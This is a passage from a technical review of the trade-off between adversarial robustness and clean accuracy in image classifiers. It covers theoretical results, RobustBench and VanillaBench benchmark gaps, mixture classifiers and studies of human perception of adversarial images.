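The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues compares the prediction on a perturbed image with the label, whereas TRADES compares it with the prediction on the unaltered image. The second term of the TRADES loss can therefore also use unlabelled images. The inner search for a perturbation must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the difference between the two predictions is smallest at the original image, where its gradient is zero.

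A larger weight 1/λ favors robustness over clean accuracy. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased the natural error from 8.7% to 18.3% and reduced the boundary error from 64.8% to 31.1%. These boundary errors come from a 20-step attack, so the true ones may be higher. The 2025 finding that TRADES can mask gradients is another reason to treat them with caution.

### The cost in training examples

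*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but takes more examples to learn than one that is only accurate. The two classes are spherical Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, centered at θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4).

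A learner can multiply each training input by its label and average the results to get weights w for a linear classifier. With n examples, w equals θ plus noise of about σ/√n in every entry. These errors mostly cancel when the classifier scores a new input, and a single training example is enough for a clean error below 1%. They don't cancel under attack, because by the dual-norm rule an l-infinity attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise of either sign in any entry increases that sum.

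For example, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, let σ be half of d to the power 1/4, and let the budget be 0.25. The averaging learner should then get approximately these results:

| Input values | Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 99.99% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 4 | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | over 99.99% | practically 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

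Schmidt and colleagues prove that about ε²√d examples are enough for this learner, provided ε is at most 1/4. They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. Clean accuracy needs only one example, so for a fixed ε, robustness requires roughly √d times as many.

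The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1 and is slightly more likely to have the sign typical of its class. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which helps explain why robust classification in l-infinity is much easier on MNIST than on colour photographs.

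The 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with a data shortage. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data. We can't use the theorem to calculate how many photographs would be enough, because its constants are unknown for real images.

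### The cost in parameters

Fitting n training points usually takes about n adjustable parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the number of input values. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance σ², and a model with N parameters fits the training data with an average squared error of σ² − γ, so that it has fitted part of the noise. Then, up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

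$$\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}}.$$

The theorem requires isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

The proof starts with one fixed function whose Lipschitz constant is K. Because its values concentrate, it can't take the value +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and −1 on another. One of these values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/K²). The chance that the function matches n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/K²). A model with N parameters of limited size behaves like a collection of roughly exp(N) different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

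$$\exp\!\big(N-nd/K^2\big).$$

This is practically zero unless N is at least about nd/K². Keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with the size of the problem therefore takes about nd parameters. That many are also enough in typical cases, since placing a smooth bump on every training point takes d + 1 parameters per point.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. If the digits vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions, the law requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and was still rising at 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robust networks at the time had at most 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative. The ImageNet estimate assumes 14 million images, but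 the usual training set has about 1.28 million, and using that number would lower the estimate elevenfold.

The law concerns models that fit noise in the training labels. Fitting noise does not improve accuracy on new inputs, so the law does not imply that a small robust model must be inaccurate on them. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level would avoid the conclusion. A model can also satisfy the law without being useful. The function with a bump on every training point is smooth, but it outputs zero far from the training data.

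Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) relaxed the assumptions about the data in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proving a lower bound of order √(n/N) for any bounded data. Because this bound lacks the factor d, it no longer calls for d times as many parameters as training points. They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) for models of any size, which matters only when the number of examples is more than exponential in the dimension. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended such laws from squared error to common classification losses.

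### Robustness in one norm against another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used the task of Tsipras and colleagues to show that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. Reversing the strong feature takes a change of 2 to a single value, which an l1 budget of 2 permits. Reversing the 10,000 weak features takes a change of 0.06 to each, or 600 in total, which exceeds that budget.

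| Classifier | Clean accuracy | l-infinity budget 0.06 | l1 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.86% |
| Always the same answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

They prove that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks. The l-infinity attack can reverse the weak features of an input with label +1, and the l1 attack can reverse the strong feature of an input with label −1. The two altered inputs then have identical distributions, but the correct label is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. A classifier's accuracies on them therefore add up to at most 100%, and the same is true with the labels exchanged.

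The conflict between the norms would remain even if the strong feature were always right, so that a classifier could have perfect clean accuracy and perfect l-infinity robustness. But the argument needs a task in which a few values carry one signal and thousands carry another. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l-infinity perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

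Their networks trained against several kinds of attack at once were also less robust, usually by 5 to 10 percentage points, than networks trained against each attack separately. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) used a different training method and achieved 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could choose among l-infinity, l2 and l1, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues measured rankings that change sharply with the norm, which suggests that the problem persists. These experiments do not rule out a network that is robust to all the norms on photographs.

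### How far apart real classes are

If images with different labels are always far enough apart, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the l-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The datasets included SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into broader ones.

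| Dataset | Budget | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The ratio in the last column must be at least 2 for the balls around both images to fit between them, and it is in every case. For MNIST, the ratio would still be about 2.5 at the more common budget of 0.3. The figures leave out a handful of SVHN and ImageNet images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. Distances from test images to training images of another class were slightly larger.

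Yang and colleagues then prove that separation is sufficient. If any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. This is a prototype classifier with every possible member of a class as a prototype. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others, so its certified radius is at least r.

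The theorem requires separation between all images that could occur, but the measurement covers only those in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. However, this is weak evidence in high dimensions. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from the task of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features. Each pair has so many random differences that at least one is nearly always large, so the closest two inputs with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart in l-infinity, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The dataset would therefore appear well separated, even though no classifier for the task is both accurate and robust.

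This is because the task's two Gaussian classes overlap, even though the points in a finite sample from them are spread out. A classifier that memorized the right answer around each of the 50,000 inputs would be accurate and robust on them but fail on new ones. The same measurement for photographs therefore shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible on the existing test sets, but not that a classifier can learn both from the training images.

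Yang and colleagues offer better evidence on the role of learning. The most robust methods they tested, including adversarial training and TRADES, also left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorization, narrowed the gaps and improved both clean and robust test accuracy for TRADES. If the conflict came entirely from the data, we would not expect a general remedy for overfitting to improve both.

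### Losses that more data could remove

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, studies a setting in which accuracy falls only because there are too few labelled examples. The task is noiseless linear regression, where the number to predict is an exact weighted sum of the inputs.

A small example shows how correct extra data can do harm. Let the true weights be (1, 0, 1), and let the second coordinate of the input have ten times the variance of the third. The learner has one training input, (1, 0, 0), whose true value is 1. Many weight vectors fit it, and the learner chooses the smallest, (1, 0, 0). Its expected squared error on new inputs is 1, because it sets the third weight to 0 instead of 1.

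A perturbed copy of the training input, (0, 1, 1), also has a true value of 1. When the learner trains on this copy too, the smallest weights that fit both inputs are (1, ½, ½), but the expected error rises to 2.75 because the learner has put weight on the second coordinate, which varies a lot and should have no weight.

Robust self-training avoids this by using unlabelled inputs. The learner first trains normally and predicts values for the unlabelled inputs. It then finds weights that fit the labelled and perturbed inputs while keeping its new predictions for the unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the first ones. In the example, this gives (1, 1/11, 10/11), and the expected error falls to 0.09, below that of either earlier learner. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the method removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. They contrast this with the task of Tsipras and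 colleagues, where more data cannot help because no classifier is both accurate and robust.

More data does not always reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few MNIST images, and reduced it only as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues describe an earlier analysis that could explain why the loss sometimes grows with more data and sometimes shrinks. For small perturbations, the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary learners first widened as data increased, then narrowed, and disappeared with unlimited data. A loss that grows with the dataset may therefore still disappear as more data is added.

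### How much accuracy flexible classifiers give up

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) ask how far the most robust classifier can be from the most accurate one. They consider two classes and allow any decision regions. The Bayes classifier always chooses the more probable label, so no classifier has higher clean accuracy. They prove that within any bounded part of the input space, the regions of the most robust classifier lie within a distance of order √ε of the Bayes regions. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, the distance is of order ε. The result holds for attacks in any norm.

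A rough calculation in two dimensions explains the two rates. An attacker succeeds on a strip of width about ε along the boundary, so shortening the boundary reduces robust risk. Cutting off a corner to a depth of h shortens the boundary by about h and reduces robust risk by about εh. The area cut off is about h², and the two labels there differ in probability by about h, so the cut adds about h³ to the clean error. The reduction exceeds this increase until h reaches about √ε. On a smooth curve, moving a piece of boundary by h reduces robust risk by only about εh times the curvature per unit of length and adds about h² to the clean error, so the most robust classifier moves the boundary by a distance proportional to ε.

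The calculation uses the theorem's main assumption, that the difference between the two labels' probabilities grows at least in proportion to an input's distance from the boundary. The densities of the two classes must also be continuous near the boundary.

Morris and colleagues measure accuracy as a distance between regions, and a small distance can correspond to a large loss of clean accuracy. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the averaging classifier's boundary is where the average of the weak features equals 0. Moving the boundary to 0.06 shifts it by only 0.06 in l-infinity distance but reduces clean accuracy from 99.87% to about 50%. The theorem includes such effects in a constant that depends on the data.

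The proof by Tsipras and colleagues covers any classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the result as one about linear classifiers and contrast it with their own flexible ones. Flexibility therefore can't be what separates the two results, which differ in the data and the budget. The strong feature in the task of Tsipras and colleagues takes only two values, which violates the assumption of continuous densities in the theorem of Morris and colleagues. That theorem also describes what happens as the budget shrinks for fixed data, while the conflict in the task of Tsipras and colleagues appears at a budget large enough to reverse the weak features.

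The contrast does fit an earlier theorem by Nakkiran, which Morris and colleagues also cite. For a particular task, every linear classifier satisfies

$$(\text{robust risk})+(\text{standard risk})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

for some positive γ. If γ were one half, a linear classifier with a clean error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. Nakkiran attributes this to the simplicity of linear classifiers, and proposes that a more complex classifier could be both accurate and robust.

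The October paper includes a version for finite data, but the number of examples it requires grows as 1/ε raised to a power between 1.5d and 3d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so with a budget of 8/255, even the smaller power gives a number with almost 7,000 digits. The guarantee is therefore useful only for data with very few dimensions.

### When both optimal learning rates are out of reach

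Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* that a conflict can remain even when clean and adversarial error both shrink to zero. They study how fast a classifier's excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds the Bayes classifier's clean error, can fall as the number of examples n grows, in the worst case over a family of tasks. The attacker can change each input by at most r in l2 norm.

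Tasks in the family can have regions where the probability of label 1 wobbles slightly above and below one half. Changing the prediction to follow a wobble creates a new decision boundary, which adds about r to the error under attack. Ignoring a wobble of width h adds about h² to the clean error if the probability changes at a steady rate. A robust classifier should therefore ignore wobbles narrower than about √r, while an accurate one should follow every wobble detectable in the data.

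Zhang, Peng and Yang analyze a case with one input value and r = n^(−1/2). Ordinary learning can reach a clean excess of order n^(−1/2). The best adversarial excess is of order n^(−3/8), but a learner that keeps the best clean rate can only reach n^(−1/3). With a million examples, and ignoring constants, that learner's adversarial excess would be 1.0% instead of 0.56%. To get the lower figure, it would have to accept a clean excess of about 0.56% instead of 0.1%. Both increases are small, and the ratio between the two adversarial rates grows only as n^(1/24).

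If the probability is equally smooth in all d directions, with smoothness β, the two optimal rates are incompatible when

$$n^{-\frac{\beta+1}{2\beta+d}}\;\ll\; r\;\ll\;1.$$

With a million examples and β = 1, the lower end of this range is 0.0001 for one input value and 0.99 for 3,072 values, again ignoring constants. The second case leaves almost no range. With so many dimensions and so few examples, ordinary estimation error outweighs the effect of the attack. The result therefore can't explain losses on photographs unless the photographs' labels depend on far fewer dimensions.

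The incompatibility theorem also requires β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, where α describes how rare uncertain inputs are. The share of inputs whose label probability is within t of one half must be at most proportional to t^α. In the example, α is one half, so uncertain inputs can be fairly common. Under the assumptions of Morris and colleagues, the probability moves away from one half in proportion to distance, which corresponds to α = 1 and β = 1. Then αβ is exactly 1, so the theorem does not apply, and the October and November results are consistent.

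### The assumptions on each side

| Result | Assumptions | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The budget can reverse the weak features, the strong feature is sometimes wrong, and the original label stays in force | The conflict remains |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Two noisy Gaussian classes, and few examples compared with the number of input values | The conflict disappears |
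| Tramèr and Boneh | One signal is easy to reverse in l1 and the other in l-infinity | The conflict between norms remains |
| Yang and colleagues | All possible inputs of different classes are at least two budgets apart | An accurate and robust classifier exists |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Noiseless linear data, and perturbations that don't change the true value | The loss of accuracy disappears |
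| Morris and colleagues | Continuous densities, clear labels away from the boundary, and unrestricted classifiers | The regions differ by a distance that shrinks with the budget |
| Zhang, Peng and Yang | The worst case over tasks with many uncertain inputs | A cost that depends on the budget remains |

Photographs probably meet some of the conditions on both sides. Ilyas and colleagues showed in training experiments that photographs contain predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, as the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires. But the size of the conflict in that theorem depends on p, the reliability of the features that the attacker can't reverse. At p = 0.7, a classifier that relies only on those features loses about 30 points of clean accuracy. At p = 0.99, it loses about one point and could be 99% accurate both on clean inputs and under attack. Nobody has measured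 p for photographs. The accuracy loss in trained networks is at most an upper estimate of the unavoidable loss, because it also includes any loss from too little data or imperfect training.

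## Benchmark measurements of the accuracy lost

The accuracy lost to robustness is an ordinary network's clean accuracy minus a robust network's. Public leaderboards list clean accuracy for well over a hundred robust models, but the apparent loss also depends on which ordinary network we compare them with, and this choice can double it.

### How RobustBench scores a model

RobustBench has separate leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Croce and colleagues, who run it, test each submitted model with AutoAttack instead of relying on the developers' figures. Each of AutoAttack's four attacks runs only on images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. If somebody later finds a stronger attack on a model, they add the lower result as the "best known" robust accuracy and rank the model by it.

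The rules exclude three kinds of model: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimization loop to classify an image. Athalye and colleagues found that such designs often mask gradients. Each one needs its own attack, which is slow and hard to standardize. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may exclude some good defences, since randomness can improve robustness and even provide certificates, but they considered reliable scores more important than covering every method.

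Some models that follow the rules still get inflated scores. One network's reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and repeating the gradient-free Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.4%. Within AutoAttack, Square Attack had found many adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, which is a sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack now warns the user whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

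### The gap to ordinary models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. Some of the ordinary results came from Papers with Code, a site that collects published scores. Bunzel also looked up the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture as each robust model, or a similar one if there was no exact match.

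The table gives the average number of percentage points by which the robust models trail:

| Track and budget | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Matched architecture | Exact matches only | Ten most robust, against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
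| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Several of the paper's figure captions contradict these numbers. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, but the average in the tables is 87.5%.

The gap varies widely among the CIFAR-10 models. The largest, 54.8 points, belongs to a five-layer network trained for certified robustness, which has a clean accuracy of 44.7%. The 98 "robust" models also include four failed defences, which RobustBench lists with less than 2% robust accuracy. One of these has the smallest gap of any exact match on that track, 2.2 points, because it gained almost no robustness.

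Bunzel chose the ten most robust models by their AutoAttack scores alone. One of the ten CIFAR-10 models scored 71.3%, but perturbations made for the network it was based on reduced its robust accuracy to 64.2%, which puts it sixteenth on the leaderboard. Choosing the ten by best known robust accuracy instead would change their average gap only from 5.9 to 6.0 points.

### How the comparison changes the cost

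The CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity track trail the best ordinary model by 12.0 points on average, but trail ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture by only 7.6. The larger gap also includes the effects of better architectures and training data. Comparing each model with the best ordinary one available in its publication year changes the larger gap little because ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy had already reached 99.4% in 2019.

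Consider one robust network on the leaderboard, a WideResNet-28-10 (a common convolutional design) with a clean accuracy of 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 67.31%. Its cost could be any of these:

| Ordinary model used for comparison | Its clean accuracy | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best on Papers with Code | 99.50% | 7.1 points |
| Median on Papers with Code | 98.90% | 6.5 points |
| WideResNet-28-10, VanillaBench's figure | 96.00% | 3.6 points |
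| WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench's figure | 94.78% | 2.3 points |

The last two rows use the same architecture, so the difference between them probably comes from training. Even these comparisons don't isolate the accuracy lost to robustness, because the robust network also learned from 20 million synthetic images. Training an ordinary network on the same images might make it more accurate too.

On ImageNet, the gap is 17.9 points against the best ordinary model but 9.5 against the median. The best ordinary model, CoCa, was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, while 29 of the 30 robust models used only the standard training set. Bunzel also calculated the gaps without models that used extra data, but CoCa evidently wasn't filtered out, because its 91.0% is still the top score in that version. The architecture comparison may understate the gap, because it uses an older set of ordinary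 networks from a public library that also has versions trained with an improved recipe.

Of the 184 models with an architecture match, 94 have only an approximate one. For example, Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, a large network used by many leading entries, and substituted the 95.34% that the smaller WideResNet-40-8 reaches on CIFAR-10. That figure is lower than the 96.00% for WideResNet-28-10, so it may understate the large network's ordinary accuracy. Using only exact matches increases the average CIFAR-10 gap slightly, to 7.9 points in l-infinity and 4.0 in l2.

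On CIFAR-100, the gap falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points with exact matches, but much of this change seems to come from mistakenly using a CIFAR-10 accuracy as a baseline. Bunzel puts a robust model with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points behind its approximate match, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. That is the CIFAR-10 figure for WideResNet-40-8, whereas an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Nine of the 38 robust models use WideResNet-70-16, alone, with a modification or in a mixture. If all nine had the wrong baseline, replacing it with 80.75% would reduce the average gap to about 14.0 points, the same as with exact matches.

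### How the leading models are trained

Most of the leading models still use adversarial training, with more data and larger networks than in 2018. These are some of the main CIFAR-10 results at an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
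| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of two classifiers, 2024 | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| Vision transformer, 50 million synthetic images, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | – |

The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. One method on the leaderboard reached 85.3% clean and 57.1% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-34-10 trained without synthetic images. With a WideResNet-28-10 and 20 million synthetic images, it reached 92.2% and 67.7%. The architectures differ a little, but the size of both gains suggests that a shortage of data had caused part of the accuracy loss, as we would expect from the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues.

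Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect of synthetic images more directly. They trained a vision transformer with TRADES on different mixtures of real and synthetic images:

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40 steps of projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
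| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Training on synthetic images alone worked almost as well as the best mixture. The robust accuracy figures would probably be lower under AutoAttack, which Wu and colleagues did not use for this comparison because it needs more computation.

Training for much longer than usual also helped. A large transformer reached 94.75% clean and 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs, and 95.76% and 74.97% after 10,000. Both accuracies were still rising, so shorter training had also reduced accuracy. The final model's robust accuracy is 1.3 points higher than that of the best convolutional network on RobustBench, and its clean accuracy is 2.1 points higher. However, RobustBench does not list this result, and stronger attacks may lower the robust accuracy.

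Some accuracy loss comes from poor settings. Wu and colleagues raised the TRADES weight on robustness from 2 to 6 for a smaller transformer. With these data and this architecture, the higher weight lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% without improving robust accuracy, which fell slightly from 71.2% to 70.7%.

MeanSparse modifies a trained network by replacing small variations in its activations with their average value, on the theory that these variations matter little for clean accuracy but help carry adversarial perturbations. Added to the leading convolutional network, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. VanillaBench uses this figure, which made MeanSparse the most robust model on the track. But replacing the variations also removes their gradient, which the attack needs. When attackers used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, as Athalye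 and colleagues had done, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. The same happened to a second CIFAR-10 network and to one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where AutoAttack's 44.78% fell to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified network. There is no good evidence that MeanSparse made any of the three networks more robust.

On ImageNet, the most robust model in VanillaBench is a large transformer with MeanSparse, which has 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack could lower the second figure too. Wang (2024) attributes much of the earlier progress on ImageNet to larger models in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that replacing a transformer's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional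 layers also improved robustness.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

A different approach leaves both networks as they are and combines their answers. Let g be the class probabilities from an accurate ordinary classifier and h those from a robust one. The mixture gives class i the probability

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x),$$

where α is at least one half, so the robust classifier has at least as much influence as the ordinary one.

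The method works because robust classifiers are usually much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Suppose the robust classifier's weight, α, is 0.6 and the ordinary classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1. On an unaltered picture of a cat, the robust classifier wrongly gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.3. The mixture gives "cat" 0.58 and "dog" 0.30, which corrects the mistake. On an attacked picture of a dog, the ordinary classifier again gives "cat" a probability of 1, but the robust one gives "dog" 0.85 and "cat" 0.05. The mixture then gives "dog" 0.51 and "cat" 0.43, so the attack fails.

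An attacker who controls the ordinary classifier's answer completely can add at most 1 − α to a wrong class. The robust classifier's answer therefore wins if its lead over every other class exceeds

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

which is about 0.67 in the example. If that lead holds at every point of the norm ball, the mixture is robust there too.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, improved the mixture without further training of either network, by reshaping the robust classifier's scores so that large leads grow and small ones shrink. They chose the reshaping's three adjustable numbers and α so that 98.5% of the predictions that were correct under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 kept a large enough lead, while as few mistakes as possible on unaltered images kept one.

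On CIFAR-100, the mixture raised clean accuracy from 75.22% to 83.08%, while robust accuracy fell only from 42.67% to 41.80%. On ImageNet, it reached 81.48% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy. Each prediction takes at least 25% more computation than with a leading robust classifier alone. Bai and colleagues trained a single TRADES network of the same total size as a mixture, but it did no better than a smaller one, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. They did not adjust the training settings for the larger network, though doing so might have helped.

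The mixture's extra correct answers are not robust. On CIFAR-100, an attacker could flip the robust classifier's correct answer on at least 33% of the test images, and the mixture's on at least 41%. The mixture is more accurate than the robust classifier on clean images and almost as robust under attack. But its high clean accuracy doesn't show that one network can learn to be both more accurate and equally robust.

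Mixtures also complicate the comparison in VanillaBench. Among l-infinity models on CIFAR-10, an earlier mixture has the smallest accuracy gap to an approximately matched architecture, at 0.11 points. That architecture is an ordinary WideResNet, but the mixture contains a ResNet-152 that handles most of the difficult clean images.

### Robustness outside the scored budget

A RobustBench score covers one norm and one budget, and developers usually train for the same norm. Talluri attacked ten of its CIFAR-10 l-infinity models in l-infinity, l2 and l1, and reports that testing several norms exposed failures that the standard score hid. The l2 and l1 attacks were less thorough than AutoAttack, so they may have missed other failures. Robustness can partly carry over to other norms. In the ImageNet experiments of Singh and colleagues, the changes in architecture and training improved robustness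 to l2 and l1 attacks, which the networks had not trained on, more than robustness to l-infinity attacks.

Croce and colleagues warn that a good benchmark score does not make a model safe to deploy, because real attacks may not fit any of the tested norms. In their original analysis, robust networks tended to do better than ordinary ones on images with common damage such as noise or blur. But l-infinity training made networks worse at detecting images that belonged to none of their training classes. It also widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, mostly because the robust networks' confidence was too low. Rescaling the confidence scores removed much of this gap.

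### Whether the remaining loss is inherent

The 2025 transformer scores 8.6 points higher than the 2018 adversarially trained network in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 30.9 points higher in robust accuracy, so the early networks lost much more accuracy than they needed to. The transformer's clean accuracy (95.76%) is also higher than that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench (94.78%), though an ordinary transformer with the same training data might score higher still.

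The most direct way to measure the remaining loss of accuracy would be to train the same architecture twice on the same images, once with attacks and once without, and tune each version separately. Bunzel proposes part of this, training ordinary versions of the large WideResNets that have no published accuracy. The result would still depend on the training method, since a better method could close a large gap, as happened with much of the 2018 gap. A gap of zero, however, would show that the architecture can reach that level of robustness on that dataset without losing accuracy.

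## Studies with human observers

Researchers who measure robust accuracy on photographs assume that people would still give the original label to every image in the norm ball. Experiments can test this assumption, and also whether the perturbations that fool networks affect people.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on attacks transferring from networks to people, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once and gave each an extra first layer that blurred the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. They limited each perturbation to 32/255 in l-infinity norm, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. Each of 38 participants saw a photograph for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and then chose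 between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

A perturbation that large might cause mistakes simply by degrading the picture, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The inverted perturbations had the same size and texture, but they changed the predictions of two separate test networks less than 1.5% of the time.

| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
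|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and the same number of participants for each choice, and may use the same data. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the unflipped perturbation than with the flipped one.

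Elsayed and colleagues also made people choose between "cat" and "dog" for photographs that showed neither, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog". People picked the class the attack targeted more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see. This bias was significant in quick answers but not in slow ones.

Elsayed and colleagues argue that they fooled people without changing what the pictures showed, because someone with unlimited time generally still sees the original class. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this with 50 people, using the cat and dog images. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with a flipped version of it. Most answers were correct, but perturbations with a budget of 32/255 may hide some of the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

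### Small budgets and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and nearly 400 people in each. They expected that people asked to label a single image would almost always go by the main object. So they showed two perturbed copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given class. In one version, the photograph might show an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When asked which looked more like a cat, someone unaffected by the perturbations would choose the "cat" copy half the time.

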